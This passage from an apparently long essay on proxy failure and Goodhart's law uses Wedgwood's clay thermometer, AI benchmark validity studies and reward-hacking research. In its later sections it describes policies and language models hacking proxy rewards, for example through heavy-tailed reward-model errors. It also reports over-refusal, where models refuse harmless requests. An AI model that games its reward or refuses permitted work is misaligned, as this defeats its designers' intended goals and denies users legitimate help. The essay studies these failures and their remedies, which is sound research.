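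The faulty answer key shows that a proxy can fail within the checked range. This is compatible with the version of the range-relative view that is about tracking ranges, because a defender can say that the scores fail to track knowledge of the rules wherever the faulty question matters. But the example also shows that a check is only as good as what the checker compares the proxy with. If a second marker used the same key, the two sets of scores would agree perfectly even though both were wrong.

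Reynolds is mainly concerned with claims that rest on several studies. One study might show that a model answers benchmark questions well, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a different product's memos. Even if both studies are sound, they don't show that lawyers will catch the first model's errors, because the lawyers weren't checking that model's output. He cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or invented content, because of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

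### Thermometers beyond the range of mercury

People who extended the temperature scale had to decide what their instruments were measuring at temperatures where no accepted instrument worked. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells their story in a book, which NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* summarize and quote.

The mercury in Johann Gmelin's thermometer froze in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, and he wrote that its reading of −120°F "left us no doubt of the excessive cold". Joseph Braun saw mercury freeze in a mixture of nitric acid and snow in 1759–60, and Thomas Hutchins put its freezing point at −40°F in 1781–82. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured it as −40.5°C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature from the electric current produced by heating a junction of two metals. He had compared the thermocouple with an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within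 half a degree of his result. These instruments relied on different physical effects, so their agreement was unlikely to come from a shared error.

High temperatures were harder to measure. Mercury boils below red heat, where a potter's kiln begins to be useful, and the English potter Josiah Wedgwood had no way to record how hot his kilns were. In *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer* (1782), he complained that "red", "bright red" and "white" heat were indeterminate expressions. He had tried recording which part of which kiln a piece came from, but this was no use to anyone with different kilns, and workmen did not always fire the same kiln to the same heat.

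Wedgwood's solution relied on clay shrinking when fired and staying shrunken when it cools. He made small pieces of clay half an inch wide, and a brass gauge with two straight sides, half an inch apart at one end and three tenths at the other. After firing, a piece slid along the gauge until it stuck, and one of 240 marks gave the reading. Each mark stood for shrinkage of one 600th of the original width. The scale began at a red heat visible in daylight. Wedgwood said that the pieces responded only to the degree of heat, not its duration, and that three minutes in the fire was enough.

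Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), described his clay scale as standing "in a detached state", unconnected to the mercury scale, because the clay began to shrink only at heats too great for mercury. To connect the two, he measured the expansion of a piece of silver in a similar gauge made of clay. Between 50°F and the boiling point of water, the silver expanded by 8 marks, or one for every 20¼°F. Between 50°F and the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, it expanded by 27½ marks, or one for every 20°F. He took this agreement as confirmation that silver expanded evenly.

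He then heated the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven, twice. The first time, the silver stood at 66 and the clay at 2¼. The second time, the silver stood at 92 and the clay at 6¼. Each silver mark equaled 20°F, counting from 50°F, so the two silver readings were 1,370°F and 1,890°F. The clay reading rose 4 degrees over those 520°F, so one clay degree equaled 130°F. Wedgwood extended this ratio to the end of his clay scale, which came out at 32,277°F.

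| Metal | Wedgwood's clay reading at its melting point | His conversion | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 27 | 4,587°F | about 1,984°F |
| Silver | 28 | 4,717°F | about 1,762°F |
| Gold | 32 | 5,237°F | about 1,947°F |
| Cast iron | 130 | 17,977°F | 2,100 to 2,190°F |

Wedgwood's conversion relied on a stretch of 4 degrees out of 240, and on silver that he had compared with mercury only up to 600°F. Silver melts at about 1,762°F, so something was already wrong at the second point, which had the silver piece still solid at 1,890°F. Wedgwood had no reason to notice this, because his own scale put silver's melting point at 4,717°F.

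No fixed number of degrees Fahrenheit per degree of clay would have made the conversion accurate. By current values, a degree of clay corresponded to about 2°F between the melting points of gold and cast iron. Chang's table gives readings of 174 and 175 for the melting point of soft iron, so between cast iron and soft iron a degree corresponded to between 11 and 18°F. Inaccurate readings may explain some of this difference, since a clay piece records the highest temperature of a firing, not the temperature at which the metal melted. Wedgwood's table also wrongly has silver melting at a higher temperature than copper, though another clay reading for silver, 22, would correct the order.

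Wedgwood did look for an independent check. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace had described a way to measure the heat in an object by the amount of ice it melts. Wedgwood tried this with a clay piece heated in boiling water and collected 22 grains of water the first time, 12 the second and less than three drops the third. On the third try he found the piece frozen to the ice, because the ice was soaking up water that then refroze. He gave up the method for the time being and published the conversion without it.

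Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* dates serious doubts to after Wedgwood's death in 1795, when the French chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau built an instrument based on the expansion of a platinum rod. Embleton, a Royal Society archivist, dates the first concerns to shortly after the 1784 paper. Guyton nearly halved the size of the degree and lowered the scale's starting point by more than 500°F, but his revised scale still put gold's melting point at about 2,500°F, more than 500°F too high.

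None of the alternatives was better justified at the time. The platinum rod was reliable only if platinum expanded evenly at high temperatures. The ice and water methods assumed that a hot object gives off the same amount of heat for each degree it cools, and timing an object's cooling assumed a law of cooling that nobody had tested at those temperatures. Their results for the melting point of silver ranged from 1,000°F to 2,233°F. Chang writes that each standard the critics preferred was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" and that the standards' main strength was their agreement with each other. Discovering the error therefore took several instruments, each with a different unproven assumption, whose readings were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's.

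Chang doesn't regard this agreement as strict proof, because it is circular to call the platinum and ice scales good on the grounds that each agrees with the other. He treats agreement as a guide for building up a concept step by step, and borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The physicist Percy Bridgman, an operationalist, would have objected earlier that Wedgwood had invented a new quantity, so converting it to Fahrenheit made no sense. Chang answers that people already had good reason to think the same property extended from warm rooms to hot kilns, because heat has effects, such as melting things, that they could follow without instruments.

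### Construct error or an unchecked range?

The false conversion supports the range-relative view, because Wedgwood extended two straight lines, one for silver and one for clay, far beyond the range where he had checked them. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this model insufficiency, except that nobody was optimizing anything.

Wedgwood reported other problems with the clay in *Additional Observations on Making a Thermometer* (1786). Pieces made from wetter or less tightly pressed clay shrank more in the same fire. Clay from a pit next to the original one, at the same depth, shrank differently. Some of the new clays shrank up to about the heat at which cast iron melts and then swelled, so a smaller piece no longer meant a hotter fire. The swelling limits the tracking range, like exhaustion in the coach's players. The effects of water and pressing occurred at every heat and are what Messick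 called construct-irrelevant variance.

Whether the pieces measured temperature depends on what made them shrink. Hotter fires caused more shrinkage, so the clay meets Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition, which shoe size doesn't meet for reading. But potters now know that the effect of firing on clay depends on time as well as temperature, and call the combination heat work. If Wedgwood's pieces behaved this way over the hours of a normal firing, he was wrong to claim that duration made no difference, and they measured heat work, not temperature alone. Calling the reading a temperature would then be a construct error, though a much milder one than treating a child's shoe size as a measure of reading ability. Heat work may be the more useful quantity to a potter who wants to know whether a batch has been in the kiln long enough.

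Wedgwood's instrument therefore had both kinds of problem. He could not have learned this from his two agreements between silver and clay, or from any number of further agreements over the same range.

### Evidence beyond more of the same

Someone can test what a proxy measures by changing the attribute and observing the score. Wedgwood did this without a second thermometer. He stood a clay rod upright in a crucible in a small furnace, where he knew the heat varied with height. The rod came out tapered, about four parts wide at the top and three at the bottom. The head teacher's extra reading lessons are also a change of this kind.

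The change has to affect the score only through the attribute, which is hard to arrange for a language model. Further training in legal reasoning, for example, would probably also make the model better at following a test's format. Varying the test is easier. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that exams taken without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from those exams can't show how a model will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle, but a version with larger numbers can.

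A second possibility is to compare the proxy with an independent measure of the same attribute, and a third is to compare it with measures of different attributes. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined these comparisons when they proposed measuring several attributes by several methods and correlating every result with every other. Two measures of the same attribute should correlate strongly even if they use different methods (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different attributes do (discriminant validity).

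The school with pupils aged 6 to 12 shows how this can expose a bad proxy. Suppose arithmetic scores also rise by 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 among children of the same age, and are unrelated to reading except through age. Shoe size then correlates at 0.75 with both reading and arithmetic. Suppose also that there are two reading tests, one perfect and one with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. They correlate with each other at 20/√425, or about 0.97, while each correlates with arithmetic at 0.75 or less. These results suggest that shoe size isn't a measure of reading in particular, even though nobody has given any lessons or tested any new pupils.

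Agreement between measures can show what they measure only if the measures are independent. When Wedgwood could no longer find clay like his first batch, he mixed a new clay with varying amounts of a substance made from alum until its readings matched those of the old one. The new pieces agreed with the old only because he had adjusted them to, so any error in the old pieces' temperature readings carried over to the new ones.

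### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Campbell and Fiske's method needs many measures of many attributes, and AI benchmarks now supply them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities such as reasoning and 39 about safety. Developers describe what their benchmarks measure in many ways, so the researchers grouped similar descriptions under shared labels such as "bias" or "refusal". They dropped four benchmarks on which the models hardly differed and four on which the results depended on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

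Researchers ranked the language models on both benchmarks in each pair and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. They also fitted two statistical models to the answers to individual questions. In one, a language model has a single underlying ability that explains its answers on both benchmarks, and in the other it has a separate ability for each. If the version with separate abilities is much better at predicting held-back answers, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

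Among the safety benchmarks labeled refusal, safety detection or bias, two benchmarks with the same label often had a correlation close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, because a word such as "bias" may cover several attributes that needn't correlate. Eronen described the same problem for impaired concentration.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, and assuming a single ability predicted answers to both kinds about as well as assuming two. Only summarization was distinct from the other capabilities.

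The scoring format also mattered. Some benchmarks use another language model to judge free-form answers, while others look for an exact match or offer multiple choices. A shared format was a better predictor of agreement between two benchmarks (coefficient 0.275) than a shared label (0.138). Similarly, the race and gender versions of one bias benchmark agreed more closely than the gender versions of two different benchmarks. In both cases, the method of measurement accounts for some of the agreement that a reader might credit to the attribute being measured.

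One case is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that is often the only bias benchmark companies report when they release a model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the task is to identify which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The size of the correlation differed by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

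The sample question makes the BBQ result convincing, because it shows how weak reasoning could lower the score. The result for DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, is harder to interpret. Models have to predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they lose points if their predictions differ by race or sex. Models that knew more did worse. The researchers suggest that these models may have drawn on what they knew about historical inequality. The correlation can't show whether the benchmark measures knowledge or whether knowledge makes models more biased in the way the benchmark was meant to detect.

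Over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, came out as a distinct attribute. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on accepting harmless ones, and a single ability predicted the two sets of answers poorly. The comparison suggests that over-refusal benchmarks catch the failure they were created to catch, which refusal benchmarks missed.

The finding that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks can't be told apart depends on which models are in the sample, so it needs more caution. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so size may play the part that age plays in the school. Reading and arithmetic are different skills, but they correlate at 0.75 across all the pupils and hardly at all within one year group.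 Desai and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, and suggest how later work could. They got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, but splitting models by date doesn't separate the large from the small. A supporter of the range-relative view would say that "these benchmarks measure the same thing" is also a claim about a range, here a range of models.

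### How often anyone looks

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Twenty-nine experts answered a fixed set of questions about each article. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. About 35% compared the benchmark with other benchmarks of the same attribute, 32% with human performance and 31% with a more realistic setting.

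The 53.4% figure is generous, because the reviewers counted articles that merely suggested their design reflected what users want. Two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other benchmarks may still measure the right thing, but their makers published no reason to think so. The review also found that 78% of the articles defined the attribute they meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested, which makes it hard to say what an independent measure of the same attribute would be.

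### What validity is and how people establish it

Freiesleben and Zezulka try to reconcile the theories of validity behind the two views in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025, revised 2026). They call Borsboom and colleagues' theory the correspondence account and Kane's the argument-based account. Following an earlier proposal by Hood, they hold that the two are complementary because the correspondence account explains what validity is (its ontology) and the argument-based account explains how people find out whether they have it (its epistemology).

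They then adopt only the argument-based account and turn it into four steps, in which researchers define the inference they want to draw, state the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a photograph-labeling benchmark that researchers long used to measure progress in image classification. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make a narrower claim, that an ImageNet score is a fairly good guide to which models are better but a poor guide to how many errors a model will make elsewhere.

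They treat whether ImageNet captures image classification as a separate inference, which needs conceptual argument more than data. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if any of a model's five guesses matched the photograph's single label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct, while two other breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as an error, even if the picture showed the dog on a street. Testing on more photographs of the same sort would not reveal this flaw, but thinking about what it means to classify an image well can.

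Under this division of labor, Borsboom and colleagues can be right that a thermometer measures temperature whatever anybody believes, and Kane can be right that nobody should say so without an argument. Larroulet Philippi makes much the same point by distinguishing validity from validation. It is less clear that Messick would accept the division, since he took himself to be saying what validity is.

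The procedure, though, mostly restates the dispute over proxies instead of settling it. The stronger range-relative view is about the ranges over which a proxy tracks its target. Those ranges exist whether or not anybody has checked them, so this view is also an account of what validity is. Leaving that question to the correspondence account decides in favor of the separate-category view without an argument against the alternative. The dispute also recurs within the procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the step from ImageNet to other benchmarks, which is a matter of range, from the step to image classification itself, which is a matter of construct, but they say that people can often treat the two as a single step, as Kane does.

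The procedure can still be useful to people who disagree about what validity is. Embleton reports that Wedgwood used his thermometer in his own factories. Someone who applied the four steps to the thermometer in 1786 would have had to drop the figure of 130°F per degree, because almost nothing supported it. They could have kept the claim that, of two pieces from the same well-mixed clay in one firing, the smaller had been in the hotter part of the kiln, at least below the heat at which some clays began to swell. That claim holds whether the clay measured temperature over a limited range or heat work.

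## Do the two failures need different repairs?

Anyone who applied Freiesleben and Zezulka's four steps to Wedgwood's thermometer would have repaired it by claiming less for it. But people who want to optimize a proxy usually need a repair that lets them keep using it. The practical argument for distinguishing the two failures is that limiting optimization pressure helps only proxies that track their targets over the ordinary range.

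The coach uses training hours as a proxy for fitness, where x hours a day give a fitness of x(10 − x). An amateur who trains for 2 hours has a fitness of 16. If the coach rewards hours without limit and the amateur trains for 9 hours, fitness falls to 9, but if the reward stops at 5 hours, fitness rises to 25. At the boot camp, a recruit who trains for 7 hours has a fitness of 21, and rewarding hours up to a limit of 8 lowers it to 16. The limit reduces the damage, but the best policy for the boot camp is not to reward hours.

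### What staying close to ordinary behavior guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a theorem about how much a limit can achieve. As before, β is the base policy, π is the optimized policy, R and P are the true and proxy rewards, J is a policy's average reward, σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Then

(J(π, R) − J(β, R)) / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, P) − J(β, P)) / σ(P) − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ].

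The left side is the gain in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe it, because nobody can observe R. The first term in the brackets is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and the designer can measure it.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, with the distance measured by the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average of (w − 1)² over the base policy's visits, where w is how often the new policy visits a combination of state and action divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is 0 if the two policies visit everything equally often, 1 if the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behavior, in the same proportions, and 9 if it keeps only a tenth. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the variance in true reward that a straight-line relationship with the proxy doesn't account for, so the penalty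 is smaller for a better proxy.

Suppose the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations and χ² is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is √0.36, or 0.6, and the guaranteed gain in true reward is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.3, the penalty is √0.91, or about 0.95. The bound is then about −0.18, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain.

A worse proxy can't give a better guarantee, even though the bound divides by r, because the proxy gain is never more than √χ². When χ² is 1, the bound is at most 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

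Liu and colleagues derive a sharper bound, which gives about 0.46 instead of 0.375 in the first case and about −0.15 instead of −0.18 in the second. The bound treats the change in behavior and the two rewards as directions, where the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is their correlation. A proxy gain of 0.9 out of a possible 1 puts the change in behavior 26° from the proxy. In the first case, a correlation of 0.8 puts the true reward 37° from the proxy. The change and the true reward are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the proxy, at an angle of 63°, and the cosine of 63° is about 0.46. In the second case, a correlation of 0.3 puts the true reward 73° from the proxy, so the angle can be as large as 98°. Since this is more than a right angle, the change might slightly reduce the true reward. The two bounds always have the same sign, so both guarantee a gain in the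 same cases. With this proxy gain, those are the cases where the correlation is above about 0.44.

Optimization can raise the true reward even when the bound is negative. Suppose both rewards are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, and the new policy keeps only the top tenth of the base policy's behavior by proxy reward. The proxy gain is about 1.75 standard deviations and the penalty is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, so the bound is slightly below zero. The true reward rises by 0.8 × 1.75, or 1.4 standard deviations.

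The theorem has two conditions that bear on the dispute. The correlation has to be above zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that fails from the start. The new policy can change how often combinations of state and action occur, but it must not visit any that the base policy never visits, because χ² would then be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a fixed function of the state and action. For example, a school might buy a child larger shoes. If the state description records only shoe size, the same state now goes with a lower reading score, and the theorem doesn't apply. If it also records how the child got the shoes, the purchase leads to a new state, and the bound is vacuous. In both cases, a strong correlation between shoe size and reading doesn't guarantee that buying larger shoes will improve reading.

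### Five tasks with and without a limit

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on their five tasks. They trained some policies on the proxy alone and others on the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, then compared their true rewards. The figures below are medians of five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | Best run with a limit | Trained on the true reward |
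|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | none |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy without a limit did worse than the base policy, and the same proxy with a limit did better. The comparison somewhat overstates the limit's benefit, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the penalty that way.

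The language model result is weaker evidence than the others. The "true" reward was the score from a larger model of human preferences, so the experiment compares one proxy with another. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on the larger model because they had found that, with enough optimization, a policy could hack it too.

The limit's effect depends heavily on how it measures distance. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in a policy's actions, whereas the theorem concerns the states it reaches. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the small differences add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The best score from penalizing actions alone was −73.4, no better than the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind,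 at any scale, can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

The insulin task is also a problem for the practical argument. Its proxy mainly measures money, while its target is the patient's health, yet the best run with a limit achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The share was about 84% in the traffic task and about 21% in the pandemic task, where the proxy leaves out political cost. For the limit to work, the proxy must correlate with the target over the ordinary range, but it doesn't have to measure the intended attribute.

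### Rare, very large errors

We can learn little from the correlation over the ordinary range about the rare states where the proxy is far too high. Those states can determine the outcome when people optimize hard.

The standard way to train a language model on human ratings is to maximize a learned reward while penalizing the model's KL divergence from its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under the new model than under the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the value and the error are independent, both have light tails (extreme values become rare very quickly), and the value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. If the error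 has a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small divergence, while the true value of their responses is no higher than at the start.

When errors are heavy-tailed, the starting model produces very large errors often enough that a new policy can gain reward by producing them slightly more often, with little KL divergence. Suppose that for any large number t, the starting model produces a response with an error above t once in t³ responses. A new policy behaves the same way except that it produces such responses a fraction 10/t of the time. If t is 1,000, then 1% of its responses have an error above 1,000, which raises its average reward by at least about 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If t is a million, only one response in 100,000 has such an error, and the average reward still rises by at least about 10, but the divergence is about 0.0003. Almost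 all responses are the same as before, so the average quality hardly changes.

The chi-squared divergence is large for this policy, about 100,000 in the first case and about 100 million in the second, because it squares the ratios instead of taking their logarithms. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies to errors like these, but only if the proxy has a finite variance. With an even heavier tail, the correlation is undefined, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

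Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, scored 16,000 responses from a language model with the larger one, and searched for strings that the larger one would overrate. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. The best string the search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. Both models are small by current standards, and light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors. The favorable result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they probably aren't.

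A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, so capping the proxy is another way to repair one that works in ordinary use. The cap has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues argue that if designers cap only the credit for a high average reward, the best policies will get nearly all of that credit from rare errors and otherwise behave as before.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked the same question about selection instead of training. In their model, the proxy is the goal plus an independent gap, and selection keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy values. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the gap has an exponential distribution, harder selection raises the expected goal until it levels off. If the gap follows a power law, in which extreme values are more common, the expected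 goal rises, then falls back to its value without selection. Past the peak, harder selection is worse than softer selection but no worse than no selection, so it would not be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold.

For gaps with long tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: select no smaller a share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all candidates. The smallest share is then about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the gap is normal, their analysis allows much stricter selection. At a correlation of 0.99, the share can be as small as roughly one in 50 billion before the proxy loses most of its connection with the goal among those selected. The rule can be too strict even for long tails. In one of their examples, where goal and gap both follow power laws,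 the rule sets the limit at about one in 256, but the harm began near one in 4 million.

People therefore can't infer from a correlation how hard they can safely optimize a proxy unless they also know something about the tail, where they have the least data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the gap between proxy and goal averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting harder on the proxy lowers the expected goal without limit, because the gap's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest. They also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user and underestimates how strongly past content shapes what the user asks for. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Actual satisfaction was 986 for the version with the highest estimate and 56,539 for the best version.

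Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and show that heavier tails are not always worse. In one case, large gaps occur mostly where the goal is low, and the expected goal among candidates whose proxy exceeds m shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. With m at 10 and the other parameter at 1, the expected goal is about 0.01 if b is 3 and about 0.001 if b is 4.

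They also call a case "benign" when the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero while the goal keeps rising to its maximum. Two normal distributions behave this way because a correlation falls when it is measured in a narrower group. Someone who took the falling correlation as a sign to stop would give up gains for no reason.

When the goal and the gap are jointly normal, the average goal changes by the same amount for each extra point of proxy, so a proxy can't work at first and break later. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1, the gap has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a covariance with the goal of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so each extra point of proxy goes with an average goal that is 0.25 lower. If the proxy's covariance with the goal were positive, more selection would always help. Limiting selection is therefore useless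 when that covariance is negative and unnecessary, except to save effort, when it is positive. It is useful only if the relationship between proxy and goal bends, which heavy tails can cause.

### Correcting the proxy and planning for the worst

Another repair is to check the proxy in the states that optimization leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. An agent first learns to maximize a proxy written by the designer. People then compare the agent's behavior with a reference policy's and say which they prefer. The method adds a correction to the proxy to fit these preferences, retrains the agent on the corrected proxy, and repeats the process.

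Many corrections would fit any set of preferences, so the method has two rules for choosing among them. If the original proxy already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the correction should stay near zero on both. If the proxy ranked them wrongly, the correction should stay near zero on the preferred run, which pushes it to lower the reward for the other. Both rules are based on the assumption that most hacked proxies are too generous in a few places and adequate elsewhere. The rules' influence fades over time in case that assumption is wrong.

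The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. After the first round of comparisons, no other method beat it on any of the four, including methods that learn a reward from preferences alone and methods that keep the agent near the reference policy. It did as well as or better than the others even when the reference policy was random. Staying close to a random policy is useless, but people can still compare the agent's behavior with it.

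The tests used noisy preferences from a simulation that knew the true reward, so they don't show how well the method would work with people who notice the wrong things. In the insulin task, results eventually got worse when training on the corrected reward ran longer than the training done while correcting it. The correction had been checked only as far as that earlier training had gone.

In principle, this repair works whether the proxy broke or was never any good, and nobody has to decide which before starting. The two failures differ in how much correction they need. A few corrections are enough if the proxy is right nearly everywhere, but if it bears no relation to the target, the correction has to supply the whole reward, and the method loses the advantage over learning from scratch that a decent starting proxy gives it. The corrected reward also depends on the judgment of the people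 who compare the runs, so if they prefer runs that look tidy to runs that help the patient, it will measure tidiness.

Liu and colleagues keep the proxy as it is and train against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and about as well on the actual true reward. Part of the improvement came from a more careful estimate of how often the trained policy reached states that the base policy didn't.

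Liu and colleagues left runs that reached such states out of the worst-case score, because the worst reward there has no lower limit, and reported separately how common those runs were. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Its advantage shrank when they scored it on features it had not seen in training. A designer who left political cost out of the pandemic proxy would have the same problem, because accounting for wrong weights on known features doesn't protect against a missing feature.

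### Matching repairs to diagnoses

The two failures do not match two separate repairs neatly, because limits do not always fix proxies that measure the right thing, and replacement is not only for the rest. The insulin proxy was an example of the first point. The frozen thermometer is an example of the second, because it measures the right attribute and still needs replacing, for instance with one of the alcohol thermometers that Pouillet used.

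| What is wrong | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy tracks the target in ordinary use, but not where optimization has led | Training hours at the amateur club | Staying near the ordinary range, or capping the reward | More checks at ordinary hours |
| Nobody knows whether the proxy tracks the target where optimization will lead | Questions asked in class, before they count toward a grade | A small trial, with the target measured directly | A higher correlation from old data |
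| The proxy measures the intended attribute, but not in ordinary conditions | A mercury thermometer in an Antarctic winter | Another instrument for the same attribute | Less optimization |
| The proxy tracks the target only through something else, and people want to know whether a change worked | Shoe size as a test of reading lessons | A measure that responds to the lessons | More pupils, or less optimization |

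A limit can help only if the proxy tracks its target over the ordinary range, as the thermometer does and shoe size does not in the earlier table. The range-relative view can describe this difference without a second category. But the separate-category view is right that the two failures differ in what evidence could reveal them and where to look for a replacement. The station in Antarctica needs an instrument that does the same job in the cold, while the head teacher needs to replace shoe size with a different kind of measure.

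### What each mistake costs

Suppose the head teacher accepts the simplest range-relative view, in which a range is a population. The natural response to doubts about shoe size is then to measure more children. The estimated correlation of 0.75 is uncertain by about 0.04 with 100 pupils and about 0.004 with 10,000. The extra data would make the head teacher much surer of the correlation, which has no bearing on whether the lessons work. A head teacher who merges the two kinds of failure could keep collecting data for years, because no result would look wrong.

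Separating the two failures makes "it measures the right thing" sound like a guarantee that the readings are accurate. Wedgwood was right that hotter fires shrank his clay more, but his figure for the melting point of cast iron was still more than 15,000°F too high.

Which mistake is worse depends on how the proxy will be used. Someone optimizing a proxy should worry more about misplaced trust, because optimization favors states where the proxy is too high. A scout who hires a random player over 6 feet may not get one whose height overstates their ability, but a scout who hires the tallest person in the country is quite likely to. Someone using a proxy to learn whether a treatment or a lesson worked should worry more about construct error, since the proxy can stay well correlated with the target and still miss the effect entirely.

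Supporters of either view can avoid these mistakes. A supporter of the range-relative view who counts the reading lessons as part of the range will check whether shoe size responds to the lessons and find that it doesn't. A supporter of the separate-category view can ask for a range as well as an attribute, as the OECD does for models of toxicity. Writing down the range and the attribute takes little work, but both views also require measuring the target in the lessons or in the reached range, which takes much more.

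### Would a fifth Goodhart type help?

Adding construct error to Manheim and Garrabrant's four types could help keep it in view. The best reason to add it is that people use the four as a checklist. Someone who checks for regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects and finds none, as would happen with the basketball quiz in the stands, may conclude that the proxy is safe. But all four types apply only to a proxy that worked to begin with.

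Each of the four types also suggests a remedy. For regressional effects, the remedy is lower expectations; for extremal effects, a limit or a wider check; for causal effects, a proxy that raises the target when people raise the proxy; and for adversarial effects, a metric that other people can't easily game. A fifth type would add the advice to find another proxy. That advice already follows from the causal type for shoe size among children, if someone considers rewarding large shoes. It would be new for proxies that failed before anyone optimized them, and for cases like the head teacher's, where nobody tries to raise the proxy.

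The drawback of calling these Goodhart effects is that the name would become less informative. At present, people who hear it can infer that optimization caused the trouble, so less optimization might help. A company that heard its basketball quiz had "a Goodhart problem" might give the quiz less weight in hiring, which would make its hiring decisions less bad but wouldn't improve the quiz.

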